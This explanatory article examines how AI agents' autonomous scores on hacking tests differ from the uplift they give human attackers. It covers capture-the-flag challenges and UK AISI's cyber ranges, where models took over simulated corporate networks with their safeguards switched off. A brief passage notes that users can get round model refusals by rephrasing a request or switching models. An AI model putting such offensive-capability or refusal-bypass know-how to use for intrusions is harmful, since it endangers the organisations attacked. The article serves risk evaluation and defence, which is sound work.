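# What AI Agents Achieve Alone in Hacking Tests, and How Much They Add to Human Attackers

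## What an agent's score measures and what uplift measures

An AI agent is a large language model with software that lets it run commands on a computer, read the output and choose its next step. AI companies, government institutes and universities now test agents on hacking exercises. Defenders need much the same hacking skills to find and repair weaknesses as attackers need to break in, so the results bear on both how dangerous a model is to release and how useful it will be to defenders.

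An agent's score is evidence of whether an AI can complete a hacking task alone. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person does with the AI than without it. A high score does not establish that hackers have become more capable, though they may have, because no hacker took part in the test.

### The exercises

The most common exercise is the capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF. The player attacks a deliberately weak program or machine and, on success, recovers a hidden string of text, the flag. A computer can check the flag, so nobody has to judge the attempt. A cyber range is a larger exercise, a simulated network on which the player can attempt an attack of many steps. The steps from first contact with the target to the attacker's goal form the attack chain, and testers often score an agent on a range by how far along the chain it gets. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on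 Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, describes two ranges it has built, a 32-step imitation of a corporate network and a 7-step imitation of an industrial control system. A penetration test has a real target, whose owner authorises people or, more recently, agents to try to break in and report the weaknesses they find.

A model's harness is the software that connects it to tools, memory and a working environment. The same model can get different scores in different harnesses. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, lists the lack of a common standard for harnesses among the weaknesses of CTFs as tests. Scores also depend on the computing budget. UK AISI found that performance on its two ranges kept rising as it let the models use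 more computation per attempt. An autonomous score therefore measures the combination of model, harness and budget.

### Three measurements and two differences

Fix one task and one kind of person. Let H be the chance that such a person succeeds alone, A the chance that the agent succeeds alone, and T the chance that the person and the AI succeed together. For the agent, "alone" means without human help beyond the initial instruction. For the person it means without the AI under test, though usually with a search engine and ordinary security tools. An agent's autonomous score on a set of tasks is an estimate of A, averaged over the set. The two differences of interest are:

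- uplift = T − H
- the team's advantage over its better member = T − max(H, A)

Researchers who study human-AI teams call a positive T − H "human augmentation" and a positive T − max(H, A) "synergy."

A alone doesn't determine either difference. For example, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment outside security in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds.

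| Task | H | A | T | Uplift (T − H) | T − max(H, A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

With the AI's help, people gained 14 points on the hotel reviews but still did worse than the AI alone. On the birds they gained less, but did better than either people or the AI alone. The AI's score of 73% is not enough to tell these cases apart. Uplift can also be negative, since a person who follows bad advice can score below H. The term is therefore something of a misnomer, as Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, their interview study of 16 researchers who have run uplift trials.

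Calculating both differences requires all three measurements. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every study of harmful uplift have three arms: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Without the AI-only arm, it argues, a study cannot distinguish collaboration from a person passing along the AI's finished solution. Few studies in any field include all three. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) gathered 1,955 comparisons of people with and without generative AI, and only 171 of them included a measurement of the AI alone. In hacking research, often tests of agents measure only A and trials with participants measure only H and T.

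### What uplift depends on

A model's uplift depends on who uses it, how they use it, the baseline for comparison and what the researchers count, so it isn't a fixed property of the model like its size.

Both H and T depend on the person. A novice has no security skills; a technical user has computing skills but little or no experience of attacking systems; an expert has attacked systems professionally. Each study draws these lines differently. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a trial by the research organisation RAND, sorted participants into novices and technical participants and left out experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses five levels, from OC1, the hobbyist, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable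 states.

Skill with AI is separate from skill at hacking. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might well succeed after six months of learning about it. It is also hard to test the right people, because criminals and intelligence officers do not volunteer for trials. Researchers instead recruit students or security professionals, who differ from real attackers in their motives and in what they stand to lose.

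The baseline is what the person could do without the AI under test, which a trial measures with a control group. The choice of baseline can change the uplift a lot. Suppose that 10% of a group can complete a task with a search engine, 35% with last year's free AI model and 40% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 30 percentage points over the search engine but only 5 over last year's model. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor could report small uplifts for years while the total grew large. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues compared this danger to the story of the boiling frog.

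Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out when a model needs extra safeguards, uses both kinds of comparison. A footnote defines the baseline for the danger threshold as a world without generative AI. But when Google decides whether it may release a model that has reached the threshold, it also considers what other public models can already do, reasoning that a release adds little risk if equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already available. That seems defensible, but readers of such a document have to check which comparison "uplift" refers to.

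Uplift also depends on how people use the AI. In chatbot assistance, the AI answers questions and the person carries out the steps, so T depends on whether the person can ask for the right thing, understand the reply and notice when it is wrong. In delegation, the person hands the task to an agent that runs the tools itself. If the person contributes nothing else, T equals A and uplift is A − H. Uplift is then greatest for the people with the lowest H, as long as they can install and start the agent. RAND has studied both settings with the same challenges. Participants in its trial used chatbots, and Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later gave the challenges to an agent, as reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Even a sound trial of chatbot assistance may give a poor estimate of what the same people could do by delegation.

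Finally, researchers can count completed attacks, steps reached, hours, money or the number of targets, and these measures can give different results. If an attacker must pass five independent steps, and AI raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing the whole chain rises from 0.5⁵ to 0.6⁵, or from about 3.1% to 7.8%. An uplift of ten percentage points on each step therefore adds fewer than five to the chance of completion. Aguirre and colleagues counted completions, progress along the chain and time. They distinguish onboarding uplift, which is help in getting started, from execution uplift, which improves every later step as well. Counting only completions would leave out help that got people through only the first two steps.

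An expert who would have got in without the AI shows no uplift in completion, but if the AI halves the work, the expert can attack twice as many targets in a month. Murray and colleagues distinguish efficacy uplift, a higher chance that an attack succeeds, from volume uplift, a larger number of attacks, and target uplift, the ability to go after bigger or better defended victims. Their models estimate yearly damage from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the harm per success. A trial with a fixed set of participants and exercises measures the chance of success, and the time participants take gives some hint about the number of attempts, but the trial cannot show how many people would take up hacking because the AI had made it easier.

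### Percentage points and ratios

The rise from 3.1% to 7.8% is less than five percentage points, but it is also two and a half times as many successes, so whether it looks large depends on whether one reports the difference or the ratio. Rises from 1% to 3% and from 40% to 42% are both two points, but the first triples the success rate and the second multiplies it by only 1.05.

Multiplying the increase in percentage points by the number of attempts gives the number of additional break-ins. An increase of two points over 10,000 attempts means 200 more break-ins, whether the starting rate was 1% or 40%. The ratio of the new rate to the old one shows how much the defenders' load grows. If the starting rate was 1%, break-ins triple from 100 to 300, but if it was 40%, they rise by only 5%, from 4,000 to 4,200.

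Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio T/H as the main measure of harmful uplift. It has no units, so readers can compare studies that use different scoring systems. They propose that studies be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, such as a fivefold rise. If H is zero, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning in itself because the AI has enabled someone to do what that person could not do at all without it.

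The ratio has two important drawbacks in hacking trials. First, because no success rate can exceed 100%, the ratio cannot exceed 1/H, so a fivefold rise is impossible for anyone who already succeeds more than 20% of the time. A threshold set in ratios would therefore tend to detect uplift for novices and miss it for experts. Second, the ratio is unstable when few people succeed without help. If one person in a control group of 40 completes a task, and ten of 40 do so with AI, the ratio is ten. One more success in the control group would reduce it to five, but would reduce the uplift in points only from 22.5 to 20. With no successes in the control group, the ratio would be infinite, even though zero successes among 40 people would not prove that H is zero in the population. It is better to report H and T themselves, so that readers can calculate both the ratio and the uplift in points.

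### Why the distinction matters

AI companies have built this distinction into their safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' thresholds for dangerous hacking ability mostly describe either a model that significantly helps people of limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or a system that carries out whole attacks without human intervention. Google defines its cyber threshold in terms of uplift. OpenAI defines its highest threshold, "Critical", by what a model does by itself, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches the level below, "High", if it can either develop working attacks on well-defended systems or meaningfully assist people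 with complex intrusions. Evidence about A can show that a model has crossed an autonomy threshold, but showing that it has crossed an uplift threshold also requires evidence about H and T.

A and uplift also relate to different dangers. A high A matters for attacks that need little human skill. If an agent can do the whole job, the supply of skilled people no longer limits the number of attacks, and the agent can work around the clock on many targets at once. Uplift matters for which existing or would-be attackers become more dangerous, and an average over all users does little to show this. Among the company thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum lists as of January 2026, Amazon's concerns a moderately skilled attacker, while Microsoft's top level covers both the low-skilled attacker and the well-resourced expert. Most of the policies focus on people of low skill and give little attention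 to the best-equipped groups, which may gain less from AI but could do the most harm with what they gain. The Forum leaves open how to weigh a little uplift for a great many novices against uplift that enables one capable group to carry out a single very large attack.

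## How a high score can go with little uplift, and a low score with much

### A task in three steps

The attack in this table has three independent steps, so the chance of completing it is again the product of the chances at each step. The numbers are made up and were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 95% | 80% | 50% | 38% |
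| Novice | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Weak agent | 90% | 30% | 5% | 1.35% |
| Strong agent | 95% | 80% | 50% | 38% |

Suppose a person works with an agent, and whichever of the two is better at a step does it. The expert is better than the weak agent at every step, so does all three and still finishes 38% of the time. The novice hands the first two steps to the agent and keeps the third, which gives a 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 2.7%, chance of finishing. The weak agent raises the novice's chance of passing step one from 20% to 90%, but raises the chance of finishing by only 2.3 percentage points.

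The strong agent also adds nothing to the expert, because the expert is at least as good at every step. It takes the novice from 0.4% to 38%. The same agent, with the same score, therefore gives the expert no uplift and the novice almost 38 points.

In symbols, let hᵢ and aᵢ be the person's and the agent's chances at step i. Then:

- A = a₁ × a₂ × a₃
- T = max(h₁, a₁) × max(h₂, a₂) × max(h₃, a₃)

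Every step the agent does badly lowers its score A, but only steps that both the agent and the user do badly lower the team's result T. So a step that the agent cannot do at all reduces its score to zero, but does not lower the team's result if the user can do that step.

A third invented agent is a specialist that never passes step one, passes step two 30% of the time and passes step three 90% of the time, so it scores 0%. An expert who does the first two steps and leaves the third to the agent finishes 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 68%, of the time, a gain of 30 points. A novice with the same agent finishes only 5.4% of the time. Testers who counted completed attacks would rank this agent below the weak one. Scoring it by how far along the chain it gets would not help, because it never passes step one. Testers would have to start a test at step three to learn how much it can help an expert.

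A laboratory trial in biology produced something like the novice's result with the weak agent, with clear gains along the way but none at the end. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the making of a virus. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the leading chatbots of the time. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps monitored, yet only 5.2% of it (four people) completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of the internet group (five people). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out either a large benefit or considerable harm on completion. The figures for single steps are more informative, although they don't show that the AI group's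 extra progress would have led to more completions given more time. RAND's hacking trial found a similar onboarding pattern.

### Overlapping and complementary skills

An agent's skills overlap with a person's when the agent is good at what the person already does well, and complement them when each is strong where the other is weak. The strong agent's skills overlap completely with the expert's, while the specialist's skills complement the expert's.

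If an agent is moderately good at everything, the people with the least skill should gain the most from it. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, fits this expectation. It reports that AI support raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among non-specialists and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists, while the gain among expert specialists was not statistically significant.

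Seniority doesn't reliably predict how much a person gains from a model's help. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, doctors of intermediate rank went from 42% to 69% correct after seeing a model's suggestions, and senior doctors went from 59% to 83%, nearly the same gain. The doctors judged the same 40 cases twice, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. But a model could plausibly complement even a senior doctor's skills on rare diseases, because the doctor has seen few of them. Hacking has many specialities too, and an expert in one may be close to a novice in another.

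The step model leaves out another way two equally good performers can help each other, because it assigns each step to only one of them and ignores the value of a second attempt by the other. Suppose the expert and the strong agent each attempt the whole task separately, and one success is enough. The chance that at least one succeeds is H + A − B, where B is the chance that both do. Each fails 62% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 0.62², or 38%, of the time, so at least one succeeds about 62% of the time and the expert's uplift is 24 points. If they succeed and fail on exactly the same tasks, the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 38% and the uplift is zero. With a correlation of 0.5 between their failures, that chance is about 50%. The agent's score is the same in all three cases, so estimating expert uplift requires knowing which tasks each of them fails,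 not just how many.

Some evidence suggests that people and agents fail on different hacking challenges. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared human teams and agents on the same 17 challenges and found that those hard for people were not always hard for agents, and vice versa. The best agent solved 12 alone. Its developers then went back to the five failures, watched the agent work and stepped in occasionally, and it solved two more. On one of these, the agent had spent its whole budget trying to run a program that needed a graphical display, which its environment lacked. With little work, a person helped it succeed by telling it to study the program's code instead, supplying a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompting it to look more widely. The two extra solves suggest uplift but don't measure it, because the developers knew which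 challenges to revisit and nobody gave the agent the same extra time without a person.

### Speed, number of targets and the cost of checking

An agent can save an expert enough time to outweigh a small loss in success rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the expert in the table works 160 hours a month and spends 40 hours on each attempt, half of them on step one. That allows four attempts and about 1.5 successes a month. If the expert leaves step one to the weak agent, the chance of success per attempt falls from 38% to 36%, because the agent passes that step 90% of the time instead of 95%. But each attempt now takes 20 hours, so the expert can make eight a month and have about 2.9 successes. A trial that gave each participant one target and plenty of time would record a small negative uplift, even though the agent nearly doubles the expert's monthly successes.

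An agent with a low score can also matter a great deal to attackers who do not care which targets they hit. If the weak agent attacks 1,000 comparable targets by itself, with a 1.35% chance of success on each, it will succeed 13 or 14 times on average. A novice working by hand might try ten targets and expect 0.04 successes. Repeating the attack on one target is less useful, because an agent that failed because it lacks a skill will tend to fail again, and repeated failures may alert the defender.

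Money, computing power and the attention each run needs limit such a campaign. The price can be low. The best agent in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* used about four hours of running time and $95 in model fees to reach a score that would have placed it second among the human teams.

Attention is harder to save, because somebody has to check the agent's answer. Suppose a job takes a person time t by hand, instructing the agent and checking its answer takes time c, and the answer is correct with probability A. If the person does the job by hand whenever the answer fails the check, the expected time is c + (1 − A)t, so the agent saves time on average only if A is greater than c/t. If the job takes an hour by hand and instructing and checking take six minutes, the agent has to be right more than 10% of the time. If they take 45 minutes, it has to be right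 more than 75% of the time.

An agent with the same score therefore helps a person more where wrong answers are easy to recognise. In CTFs, the flag makes an answer almost effortless to check. Deciding whether a suspected flaw in a program is real may take nearly as long as finding one. In reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), a plausible false lead can take up hours. The formula also holds only if the person can do the check. A novice often can't, and has to either trust the answer or discard it. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that the AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the right ones no more often, because the models frequently suggested wrong ones.

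Checking and discussion can slow experts down even when AI help improves their work. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial with 92 physicians in which help from OpenAI's GPT-4 raised scores on written cases by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. For someone with a fixed number of hours, whether that counts as uplift depends on how many fewer cases they complete.

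### Why a team can do worse than its better member

In the step model, a team never does worse than its better member, because the model assumes that each step goes to whoever is better at it. Real teams have to work out who that is, and on average they do it badly. In their 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. That shortfall is based on 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. It is probably slightly overstated, because the higher of two noisy averages tends to be too high. Their 2024 analysis also found a shortfall, in an almost entirely different set of studies that covered mostly older kinds of AI.

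The earlier analysis also split the experiments by whether people or the AI were stronger. Combinations beat the better member by 0.46 standard deviations where people were stronger and fell below it by 0.54 where the AI was stronger, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). In the 2026 data, the gain over people alone was larger where the AI was stronger. The two findings are compatible, since as agents overtake more of their users, one would expect both larger uplift and more teams that do worse than the agent would alone. Neither analysis deals with hacking in particular, and many of the experiments involve judgments that, unlike a flag, nobody can check on the spot.

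*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives an exact condition for success in judgments of that kind. It considers yes-or-no questions and assumes that the team never overturns an answer on which the person and the AI agree. It proves that the team beats both members if and only if it is right more often than not when it sides with the person against the AI, and also when it sides with the AI against the person. Each member's overall accuracy is not enough to determine whether the team will beat them both.

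They then applied this to seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. In three, the combination did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone. In one of the other four, on bleeding in endoscopy videos, clinicians alone were right in 73% of judgments, the AI in 83%, and clinicians who had seen the AI's answer in 78%. At least one of the two original answers was right in 93% of cases, so choosing better between them could have raised accuracy considerably. But the clinicians wrongly kept their own answer when the AI was correct 649 times, more often than they rightly kept it when the AI was mistaken (410 times).

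Campagner and colleagues call this kind of failure a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts do not support that explanation very well. In the endoscopy study, clinicians gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one only 75 times, and in all four failures people lost far more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Being good at choosing between the person's answer and the AI's would not help much if both were wrong about the same cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) that above a certain correlation of errors, no rule for weighing two finished answers by confidence can beat the better of the two team members. Their argument does not cover people and AI who work out a new answer together.

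A person has to get a good answer out of an AI before they can choose it over worse ones. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible. Some used one of three chatbots, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbots named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full scenario directly, but in only about two thirds when talking with participants. Participants who used a chatbot included a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of their final answers, a lower rate than the control group's.

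Most of the first loss seems to come from people leaving out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The second loss came after the chatbot had mentioned the right condition. It suggested about two conditions per conversation, most of them wrong, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. In the previous section's terms, A was 95% and uplift was negative. The chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones might lose less in conversation. But Bean and colleagues could not have foreseen the loss without real users. When they replaced the participants with simulated ones, the simulated users scored higher, and their scores were only weakly related to those of people.

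Knowing the subject does not guarantee that a person will do better with a model's help. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked on diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. The confidence interval for the physicians' gain runs from −4 to 8 points, so a modest benefit remains possible, but the physicians left most of the model's advantage unused.

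### Novices, experts and AI on the same biology questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) included all the groups that a full comparison needs: novices with internet access, novices who also had several AI models, and the models alone. It also included experts without AI on four of its eight sets of questions. Ten people without a science background answered the multiple-choice and short written questions. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, did the longer computer-based tasks, which allowed up to 13 hours at most.

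AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, after statistical adjustment. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but that is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the success rates is nearer to 3.5. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices scored 5% alone and 28% with AI, while experts scored 22%. On a test about work with human pathogens, novices scored 10% alone and 41% with AI, while experts scored 31%. The uplift is large, though the comparison with experts favors the novices somewhat, because they had up to an hour and a half per question and the experts had at most half an hour.

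On many questions, though, the novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answer. Models alone scored 49% on a test of molecular biology, compared with 25% for novices with AI. On a broader set of laboratory questions, models alone scored 61% and novices with AI scored 42%. The novices did worse even though they had far more time and could compare answers from several models, while the models answered from a single prompt.

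How participants used that freedom may explain some of the shortfall. About 83% of those with AI tried to verify its output at some point, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared different models' answers. People who lack the knowledge to judge an answer will reject some correct ones, even though checking is usually good practice. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. They did not assign deference at random, so this is only a correlation, but it fits what the endoscopy clinicians did.

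Refusals by the models probably explain little of it. About 90% of participants with AI gave no indication of trouble with the safeguards. On the long virology task, refusals lowered the models' own average, because two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts when the researchers ran them alone, and each refusal counted as zero. A person can respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request or switching models, but an automated test usually records a failure, so refusals can make A too low as well as T.

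Novices with AI did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of very hard questions, scoring 28% against 21% for the best model and 11% for the average one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that human involvement helps more on open-ended questions. The result is weak evidence for that, because some participants had found the questions online and the researchers cut that part of the study short. The long virology task also departed from the general pattern: novices without AI scored 58%, and those with it scored 53%. The researchers had given the participants, but not the models, the key scientific paper in advance, which left the AI less to add.

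### When an agent's score is a minimum for the user

Delegation avoids most of these losses and makes A − H a minimum for uplift. For the novice and the strong agent in the table, the minimum is 37.6 points. For the expert and the strong agent it is zero, so the expert could gain nothing, the 24 points from independent attempts, or any amount in between or above. For the expert and the weak agent the formula gives about −37 points, which is useless as a minimum because the expert can ignore the agent. A high score can therefore show that novices gain a lot, but a low score doesn't rule out substantial gains for anyone, as the example of the specialist agent that scores zero shows.

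The minimum holds only if the novice can reproduce the test. The novice needs the same model in an equally good harness, a similar budget and a usable instruction. In a hacking test, the tester names the target, states the goal and provides the starting access. A novice who has to supply these may leave out as much as Bean and colleagues' participants did. The real target also has to resemble the one in the test, which is doubtful if the test used a deliberately weak machine with nobody defending it.

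Safeguards can also keep a high-scoring model from helping attackers much. If a developer tests a model with its safeguards off and the public version refuses the same requests, the score is a minimum for what users can achieve with AI only if they can get around the refusals or obtain a similar model without safeguards.

Finally, the user must be willing and able to let the agent work without interfering. If a novice interrupts a competent agent to follow a hunch, or discards its correct result after a mistaken check, T can drop below A even in delegation. The novice is less likely to discard a result that is easy to confirm, such as a flag or working access to a machine. The model's score alone is not a minimum for T in chatbot assistance, where the person carries out the steps, or where the work is physical. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had to do the pipetting themselves,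 however well a chatbot could answer questions about laboratory technique.

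## Tests of AI agents working alone

In late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected simulated company network in all 12 of its attempts. No model had completed a much easier exercise of the same kind until April of that year. UK AISI built both exercises, and its tests provide much of the best public evidence on how well AI agents hack on their own. It tests models on short tasks, which it uses to calculate a "time horizon", and on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

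### Time horizons

In each short task, an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. UK AISI rates each task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, according to its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* UK AISI uses an agent's success rates to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

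The 16 minutes are the expert's time, not the agent's. They are also an average over a mixed set of tasks, and agents fail at some that people finish quickly but easily complete others that people find hard.

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Leaving out any single model moves the second estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That estimate is close to the doubling time of 4.2 months that UK AISI calculates from the software tasks of METR, a research non-profit.

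Two models then exceeded this trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, going from 16 minutes to 8 hours would take almost two years. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview about six months after Sonnet 4.5, and a later version solved all six of the tasks rated at 8 hours or more on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, and UK AISI has timed few people on them. UK AISI is unsure whether the two models are the start of a faster trend.

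The tasks are also too easy to show the length at which an agent's success rate drops below 80%, since the longest task in the set is 12 hours.

### Why a token limit understates ability

All of these horizons are for agents limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent that reaches the limit fails the task, even if it was making progress. When UK AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth long task on every attempt.

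A fixed token limit lowers the newest models' scores the most, so it can make progress look slower than it is. The Decoder, summarising a UK AISI study of seven sets of tasks, reports that larger token budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent. Agents need more tokens for tasks that would take an expert longer, and newer models gain more from a larger budget. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* confirms that the choice of limit changes how fast the best models seem to improve.

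The short tasks have a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but an attacker would have little reason to stop there. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the hardest range used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million. At that price, 2.5 million tokens cost less than $6.

More tokens bring diminishing returns. On its first two ranges, UK AISI found that agents completed roughly the same number of extra steps with each tenfold increase in computation, with no sign of a plateau.

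UK AISI keeps the limit for its time horizons because it makes old and new models comparable, and because without it the best models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. But a low limit is a poor choice for learning what a recent model can do. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the AI security company Irregular, recommends high limits instead.

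### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Short tasks test one skill at a time, and strong models now solve most of them. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of the CTFs that UK AISI rates expert-level. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Sperisen and colleagues at RAND suspect that CTFs are close to saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to distinguish between strong models.

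In The Last Ones, a UK AISI test, an agent attacks a simulated corporate network, starting with a survey of the network and ending with complete control of it. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt.

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts. The three full runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18. The next best model, its predecessor Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Most of Mythos Preview's improvement therefore came from the three runs it finished.

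Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, the 7-step industrial range, in April. But it got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers, so its failure is hardly evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Like the specialist agent in the earlier example, the model might have been useful to someone who could do the part it failed.

A few weeks later, UK AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts and about 26% to 88% for 6, so the difference between the two versions on The Last Ones could be chance.

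### Zero Energy

Both networks were poorly defended, and The Last Ones contained a planted route to the goal. UK AISI next built a range with stronger protection and no planted route, so that the models would have to find their own way in, if there was one. It published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated protection on its machines. UK AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research section and gave them no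 further guidance.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

A fault in the testing equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50. Other coverage compared those five hours with the five months that UK AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares breaking into a network with building one and involves no human attacker.

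The methods the models used to break in matter as much as their success rate. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. This behaviour is more worrying than only repeating known techniques, because defenders can prepare for those.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. A bigger limitation is that all 12 runs attacked the same network. They are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break Zero Energy, but we can't infer from them what share of companies it could break into.

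The conditions also favoured the models in several ways, most of which Zorz lists:

- UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with hacking.
- A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.
- One Windows security feature was off, because it works badly in a simulation, and the machines lacked recent security updates.
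- The range had automated protection but no security team to notice an intrusion and respond.

The effects of other differences from a real company are harder to judge. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search through. The models had no internet access, which most attackers would have.

UK AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better harness, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve them. It did not measure how much a human would add. With GPT-6.2 Astra, a human could save time or money on this range but could hardly raise the completion rate, which is already 100%. Testing a human with GPT-5.6 Sol would be more interesting, because the model failed every time alone but might still help an expert to get in.

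### What an operator would still have to supply

Someone attacking a real company would have to do what the testers did for the agent, and deal with whatever they left out.

| Need | The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Target and goal | UK AISI chose them | UK AISI chose them |
| Access | The agent began inside the network | The agent had no login credentials but, by mistake, began with a foothold |
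| Harness | UK AISI supplied it | UK AISI supplied it |
| Money | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run |
| Defenders | None | Automated protection, with nobody watching |
| Use of the result | Not part of the exercise | Not part of the exercise |

Money is the smallest of these obstacles, and the harness doesn't seem to be a large one either. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested 18 American and Chinese models, and The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that changing the harness was enough to change their ranking. The harness is therefore important, but the result also suggests that a good one need not be expensive.

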